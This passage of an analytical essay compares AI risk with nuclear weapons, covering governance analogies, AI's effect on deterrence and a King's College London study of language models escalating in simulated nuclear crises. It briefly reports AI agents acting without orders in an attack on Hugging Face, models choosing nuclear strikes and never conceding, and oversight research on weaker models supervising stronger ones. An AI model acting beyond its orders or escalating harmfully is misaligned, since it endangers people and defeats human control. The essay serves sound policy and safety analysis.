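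Others cite the calculation because nobody can make a comparable one for AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no theory from which to derive a figure, so they consider the estimates guesses.

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark said companies should calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence before they build it. He calls this chance the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project who reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million.

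Tegmark and his colleagues made a start by testing how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones in simple games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The team estimated that overseers would succeed about 52% of the time against a system rated 400 points higher in the game where oversight was easiest. But it is unclear how well results from a game carry over to overseeing a real superintelligence. Tegmark's team had to choose a stand-in for that task, whereas the physicists of 1942 knew which two quantities would settle their question.

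Even good physics left some room for error. The 1946 report ended with a call for more work, because its argument was complex and had weak experimental support. The 1954 American test whose ash poisoned the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. Toby Ord discusses both calculations in *The Precipice* as a warning that experts can get such things wrong.

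The story of the atmosphere question is a good argument for testing extreme claims, but it offers little help when a test is impossible. Without a calculation, there is as much reason to distrust an estimate of 0.1% as one of 10%. Someone still has to decide whether companies may go ahead in the meantime, and the story can't settle that, because the physicists got their answer before the first nuclear test.

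### A technology that spreads by copying

A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

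Nuclear inspectors can also draw a fairly clear line between civilian and weapons work. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. AI models have no such line, because the same system that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it and cheaply train away its safeguards.

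The builders are different too. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. In 2023, by contrast, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Tooze thinks private finance is the biggest difference between AI and the Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's remark that closing the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. Investors have staked so much on AI that a government might hesitate to slow it down even if it believed the warnings about its dangers.

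Tooze also thinks historical comparisons console people. The world survived the nuclear arms race, so calling AI the next Manhattan Project conveys danger but also suggests that the world will survive it.

People who want to control AI can answer part of this. Klyman and Piliero themselves accept that chips are a finite physical input, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's view that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if inspectors focus on hardware. But chips don't emit radiation, so they are harder to find than uranium. Hardware controls also do little about a finished model, which takes far less computing power to run than to train.

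Most of these differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons, so they give little reason to think it safer. As an invented example, suppose nine states each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The combined chance is about 0.9% a year. If a thousand groups had powerful AI and each had only a 0.01% chance, the combined chance would be about 9.5%. Copying would also spread defensive tools, but a technology can be more dangerous overall even if each group that has it is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

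One difference between AI and nuclear weapons does reduce the pressure to race. AI Frontiers points out that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs, so coming second may be tolerable. The essay concedes that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though it considers superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea. Its argument is therefore stronger for today's AI than for the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

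### Who can stop a bad decision

An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But she thinks it fails when it comes to safeguards. AI executives answer to investors, whereas voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, his cabinet can start to remove him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an illegal order.

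This makes the president look more constrained than he would be during an attack. Impeachment takes at least weeks, but a president who believes missiles are coming has only minutes to decide, so only the officers could act in time. An AI company usually spends months preparing a release, so a government that wanted to stop one would have much longer.

Gibbons makes a stronger point in her War on the Rocks essay about surety, the US Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard warheads and try to keep everyone else away from them, while AI companies earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. She concludes that if these models are as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they need the same surety, which she doubts is possible.

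### More like nuclear winter

The comparison may also point people towards the wrong kind of disaster. *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of CISAC, Stanford's international security centre, objects to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear strike. They think AI's harms resemble nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples, all already visible, are disinformation that breeds distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation and fake media that weaken democratic debate. They warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

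Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack want governments to pay attention to harms that build up before any single disaster. They don't claim that the danger is smaller, and nuclear winter would be a poor example for making it sound smaller, since in the largest war modelled in 2022 it puts far more people at risk than the explosions do.

Polarisation and distrust could kill 50 million people only through several further steps. They might weaken a government until it mishandles a pandemic, for example, or make a war harder to end. Each step has many other causes, so it would be hard to say afterwards how many deaths AI had caused. Evidence for this slow path is not evidence against a sudden one, since both could exist.

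### Talking a race into existence

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons quotes both and thinks this language is misdirecting policy. She notes that Einstein later regretted signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

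Critics of such language have a good example in the wartime race for the bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans were racing an opponent who had dropped out, and their effort produced the weapon sooner than it would otherwise have appeared. A government that describes AI as the next bomb could likewise frighten a rival into a race it had not planned to join.

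But American officials could not safely have assumed in 1942 that Germany had given up. If they had assumed so and been wrong, Hitler might have had the only bomb. The example shows how dangerous a mistaken belief about a rival can be, and it is at least as good a reason to improve intelligence as to describe the competition differently. AI companies also have commercial reasons to race, whatever anyone calls it.

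People can also use nuclear history to argue for caution. Kluth defends the old metaphors, including Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. The image illustrates Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and it gives a government a reason to slow down. The effect of the comparison may depend on whether people cite the Manhattan Project or the hotline, and nobody seems to have measured which influences officials more.

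### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offered the best-known alternative to the nuclear comparison in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products and organisations then have to reorganise around them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working routines.

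They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A model may do very well on tests and still have no money, machinery or authority. Companies can withhold these until a system has proved reliable, and keep using audits, access limits and monitoring afterwards. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would probably fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones.

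Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control over AI a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The risk of nuclear war is known to be above zero, because thousands of warheads are ready to fire. But a risk that may be zero still matters in a decision. Someone who sees a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, should act as though the risk were 2%. Further research could lower that estimate to zero or raise it to 10%, which makes the research unusually valuable.

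In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose AI controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. They argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power, and that one failure could then affect everyone. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails instead of relying on a model to refuse to write them.

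Slow adoption protects less against the two main paths to catastrophe than against mass unemployment. A group that wanted to start a pandemic would not have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI. A company can use AI in its own research, as Anthropic already does, long before most businesses reorganise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at almost everything, a level they called strong AGI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future, that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that governments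 should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The original objection therefore depends on strong AGI not being built and deployed soon. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon such systems will come and how quickly they would gain real power.

### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, security between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. She found that many authors draw lessons that don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike.

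Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Others look for mistakes to avoid. Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for it. A third group uses history to make bold ideas respectable, arguing that if governments seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body in 1946, a similar proposal for AI is at least worth discussing.

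For the second purpose, differences between the technologies are useful because they can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many authors have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most stress that software is harder to track than uranium.

However, Hatz's review included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so it was bound to draw mostly on authors who considered the comparison worthwhile. Her sample can show how they use the comparison, but not how often it misleads officials. The works are also mainly about what governments should do, and few try to establish how likely a catastrophe is.

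### Objections to the claim and objections to the policies

AI could raise the risk of catastrophe, without making it certain, even if it differs from a bomb in most respects. It would do so if at least one path to catastrophe had a real probability and AI's benefits elsewhere were too small to offset it. Two of the objections challenge these conditions directly. One is that there is no evidence for any complete path, and the other is that people will adopt AI slowly enough to keep control.

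Either could change the overall answer, though neither shows that the risk is zero. Take the earlier example in which other catastrophes have a 10% chance over a century and AI halves it. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the total rises to 14.5%. If better evidence lowered that estimate to 1%, the total would fall to about 6%, and AI would make the world safer. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so it has more ways than a bomb to reduce other dangers.

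The warning about races is a special case because it implies that careless use of the nuclear comparison could make AI more dangerous. It is compatible with the view that AI is dangerous.

The objections about scarce materials, inspections and private companies apply to policies. They suggest that copying the nuclear treaties for AI would fail, and if so, the risk is higher than supporters of such treaties hope. The Foreign Affairs essay goes further and argues that the nuclear treaties achieved less than their admirers think. Only nine states have the bomb now, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it within a decade, but South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway.

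In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than an international framework. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements that limit what states do instead of what they own. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed on rules for warships operating close to each other, including advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and neither had to give up a ship. A similar agreement could require notice of large training runs and dangerous AI incidents. It would be easier to negotiate than a ban but would leave every government and company free to build the system that others fear.

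## Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely

AI could also cause a catastrophe through existing nuclear weapons, even if no AI system ever launches one. It might make a government doubt that its weapons would survive an attack, or lead it to misread what an enemy was doing. Either would raise *N*, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear, and the first could also raise *W*, the chance of war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks armed forces have brought too little modern AI into their nuclear systems for evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. The arguments are therefore about what would have to happen for deterrence to fail.

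### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Second-strike capability depends largely on hiding weapons under the sea or on trucks that keep moving. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether AI could find these weapons.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. AI could help find them by combining faint traces from many sources, such as sonar, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a satellite might detect. But the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The defender can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so if an attacker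 missed even one submarine, its retaliation could wipe out everything the attacker hoped to gain.

Missiles on trucks are easier for AI to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search the rest. It could also learn to recognise China's launchers from photographs of them on parade in Beijing. An attacker who knew roughly where a launcher was could bombard the whole area. Suppose the launcher can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour, and the attacker's warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes would shrink the area to about 310 square kilometres, but doubling the launcher's speed would make it four times larger. The defender can also put netting over roads or build decoys,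 and none of these defences requires AI as good as the attacker's.

The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of how hard it is to find hidden weapons, even with AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay by the military analyst P. W. Singer, describes how American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, but for months Iran kept trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead could find them. In a first strike on Russia or China, the attacker would have to find nearly all of its targets within minutes or hours.

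### How sure an attacker would have to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI may make hidden weapons easier to find, but they doubt it can make an attacker certain of finding them all. Suppose an enemy has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 22% chance of destroying everything. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each target. In practice the chances would be linked, because one flaw in the tracking software could hide dozens of launchers at once, and nobody can rehearse such an attack to find the flaw.

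Missile defence could stop some of the warheads that survived a strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of a 1,000-warhead arsenal and defences stopped 80% of the remaining 50, ten would still arrive. AI might help defences tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from missile tests, which the enemy could deliberately make misleading. Decoys are also cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

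For deterrence to fail in this way, a government would have to locate almost every enemy weapon, hit each one before it moved, stop or accept retaliation from the few it missed, and believe it could do all this without having tested it. That belief is the most worrying part. In Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike, suppose the attacker loses 10 by attacking and another 1,000 if the other side retaliates. With a 10% chance of success, the attacker needs a prize worth 9,100. At 90% the prize needs to be worth only about 120, and at 99% about 20. A leader who wrongly believed a claim of 99% could therefore be as dangerous as one whose AI really was that good. Lalwani reasonably doubts that a president would accept such a claim without question, but her argument depends on the leader being sceptical.

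### Attacking the command network

An attacker that couldn't destroy the weapons might try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts, and AI could help an attacker find flaws in their software. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible of the ways AI might help an attacker disable such a network, but also the most uncertain.

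The attacker would have to cut every route at about the same time. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and states keep backup systems that use different software or none at all. Malware would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and the defender might find it before it was used. The attacker couldn't test the malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

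Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Soviet engineers designed the semi-automatic Perimetr system for the same situation. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, and a delay helps only an attacker that can find the weapons in the meantime.

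The defender might also start the war. A government that found malware in its warning satellites during a crisis could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to attack. If it decided that an attack was coming and that its weapons would not survive, it might fire first. Horowitz adds that if a country runs its conventional and nuclear forces through the same networks, even a conventional war could put its nuclear systems at risk. AI agents acting without orders, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack, would add to the confusion, because a government in a nuclear crisis might have only hours to trace an intrusion.

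### Trusting a machine's warning

Armed forces could use AI to detect missile launches, where a mistake could be fatal. No recordings of large nuclear attacks exist, so developers would have to train the system on simulations. It might fail in situations the simulations left out, or when an enemy fed it false data.

People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it didn't point out, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003 American crews shot down friendly aircraft because they had too much confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe.

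The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 ended safely partly because several people could judge them separately. If the same AI system advised the duty officer, the command centres and the head of state, one error could mislead them all. For a war to start this way, the system would have to report an attack that was not happening, officers would have to trust that report over their other sensors, and the leader would have to launch without waiting to see whether any missiles landed.

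Shorter warning times would make that last step more likely. Singer is most worried about hypersonic boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to steer around radars and defences. Because the defender detects them later, he thinks they could cut the time to decide from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. The lost time matters most to a government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits, because one with submarines safely at sea can wait to see whether the attack is real.

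Horowitz likewise thinks that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. Vulnerable nuclear states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. If so, better tracking of hidden weapons could raise the risk of accidents even if nobody used it to attack, because states that feared losing their weapons would automate more of their response.

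He expects trust in AI to change with experience. At first people overrate a new technology, then accidents may make them trust it less than it deserves, and eventually their expectations match its performance. The first period is the most dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. But armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of them, so both have reasons to be cautious even then.

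### The King's College London simulations

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

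On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40.

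Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). He set the threshold at 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Two actions that score higher are threats against cities rather than strikes, so if he counted by score alone, a game with such a threat but no nuclear strike would also count as nuclear use.

Some reports wrongly said that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That figure is a share of games, not of the models' choices. The models made about 650 choices in all, and only 28 of those made before the last turn of a game scored 450 or more.

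All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. But no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear escalation made an opponent back down after only four of those 28 choices.

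GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An AI adviser that looks restrained in one test may therefore not stay restrained when it is about to lose.

The rules and scenarios account for much of the high rate of nuclear use. A model could win by holding more territory, regardless of how many people its attacks would have killed. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were warned that their government would be destroyed and told that all options had to be considered. Payne admits that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

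No people played, so the study can't show that human leaders would have done better under the same rules. But Payne cites a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) which, by his summary, found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models have become more coherent. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a version of GPT-4 that its developers had not trained to follow human preferences launched a full nuclear attack and explained, "I just want to have peace in the world." Payne's models gave reasons a strategist would recognise, which could make their advice more persuasive.

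### Would a government let AI decide?

Singer objects that such simulations study an unlikely situation, because no government will hand the launch decision to a machine. Political leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, and he doubts that an American president would let AI choose even a Supreme Court justice. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

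Armed forces also have little to gain from such a system. They use AI in conventional war to find moving targets and strike them quickly and repeatedly, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

This argument is convincing about the order to launch. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes giving that decision to language models. But a president who would never obey a machine still has to learn, from people or machines, whether missiles are coming and what the options are. Singer accepts that AI can mislead people at this earlier stage. He notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online, and he thinks leaders who don't understand the technology may misjudge their own strength and their enemy's.

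### Fighting before a rival's AI is ready

A government might also go to war because it feared what a rival's AI would soon be able to do. American officials had a similar fear when they considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964. But the two leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either one's data centres could bring nuclear retaliation.

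Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project would give it lasting dominance, *e* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *H* the harm of being dominated. Let *s* be the chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war costing *L*. Leaving out the ordinary costs of fighting, attacking pays if

*q* × *e* × *H* > *s* × *L*

Suppose a government thinks *q* is 20% and *e* is 50%, and considers domination half as bad as nuclear war. It should attack only if the chance of the attack causing nuclear war is below 5%. If it were certain that the rival was about to dominate it, the limit would rise to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fear of AI could lead to war without anyone being reckless by their own standards. Before attacking, the government would also have to think that sabotage, spying or a deal could not prevent domination at lower risk.

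Nuclear weapons limit this fear as long as they still work. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on matters that Moscow would risk nuclear war over. A country that fell behind in AI but kept a secure deterrent would have similar protection. That would make *H* much smaller and weaken the reason to attack. The motive for preventive war is therefore strongest if governments believe that AI will soon make their deterrents useless, whether or not they are right.

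### If AI advances very quickly

The sceptical case assumes that defenders have time to respond. They usually have had time, though they have not always responded soon enough. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but that the Americans never tracked its submarines well enough to disarm it.

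AI that sped up research could leave a country's submarines exposed for longer. Suppose one country takes ten years to develop a way of finding submarines, its rival learns of the work after six, and the countermeasure takes five. The rival's submarines are then exposed for one year. If AI lets the first country finish in one year, and the rival learns of the method only then, they are exposed for all five years. Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves abruptly, "could really change the calculus". Winter-Levy cites a forecast by Tom Stefanick that submarines will stay safe for another 20 years, but such forecasts are less reassuring if AI might compress 20 years of research into two.

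After inventing new sensors, the leading country would still have to build them, put them in the sea and keep the other side from removing them. Interceptors also take years to produce. The country's advantage would probably appear first in cyberattacks and in the analysis of images that satellites already collect, because these need only better software. Defenders can counter some of these advances quickly with decoys and netting.

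A country that could disarm its rival would also need a reason to do it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. But the weaker side can't count on such restraint, and may not know whether its rival can disarm it. It could put more missiles on alert, plan to launch on warning, or let officers fire without approval if they lose contact with the capital. Any of these would make a false alarm more dangerous. A fast takeoff could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if the leading country never developed a way to disarm its rival.

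### How AI could reduce the risk

Better warning is the most direct benefit. Horowitz suggests that AI could recognise a real launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think, and might avoid some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. Too little trust would then also be dangerous, because officers might ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm.

AI could reduce false alarms and still raise the risk of nuclear war if leaders believed the remaining ones more readily. If it cut the number of serious false alarms to a tenth but made leaders 20 times as likely to launch after each one, the yearly risk of a launch caused by a false alarm would double. The benefit depends on keeping people and separate sensors in the process even after people have come to trust the AI.

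AI could also help hide and protect weapons. Russia and China can use networks of underwater sensors to guard their submarines close to home, and every nuclear state can use AI to look for flaws in its own command network. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines able to stay at sea for months or longer might make a small arsenal harder to destroy. But they would have no crew on board to prevent an accident. Russia says it is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, though outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment.

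AI could also help verify arms control agreements. Governments already use satellites to check each other's missile forces, and AI could examine far more images than human inspectors can. That would be especially useful now that New START and its inspections have ended. But a system that can count every mobile launcher may also be able to locate them all for an attack. States that depend on mobile launchers would probably want limits on how precise or recent the images could be.

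### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In spring 2026 Horowitz listed these four states as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on his list.

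The main American commitment since then is a domestic law, Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which was enacted in December 2024 and calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Sixty countries have also endorsed a broader declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 could help after an accident, but it does not limit the use of AI in nuclear forces.

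Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered handing the decision to AI. He would rather governments regulate hypersonic weapons, which already exist and which other states can at least observe in tests. Inspectors cannot easily check what software another country's command network runs.

The promises also cover only the final decision to launch. A president with five minutes to decide and a screen showing an attack as 98% certain would still count as a human in the loop. Horowitz suggests that governments could also agree on human involvement in early warning. Such an agreement would be just as hard to verify, but each country would have a selfish reason to comply, because a false alarm in its own system could start a war that destroyed the country.
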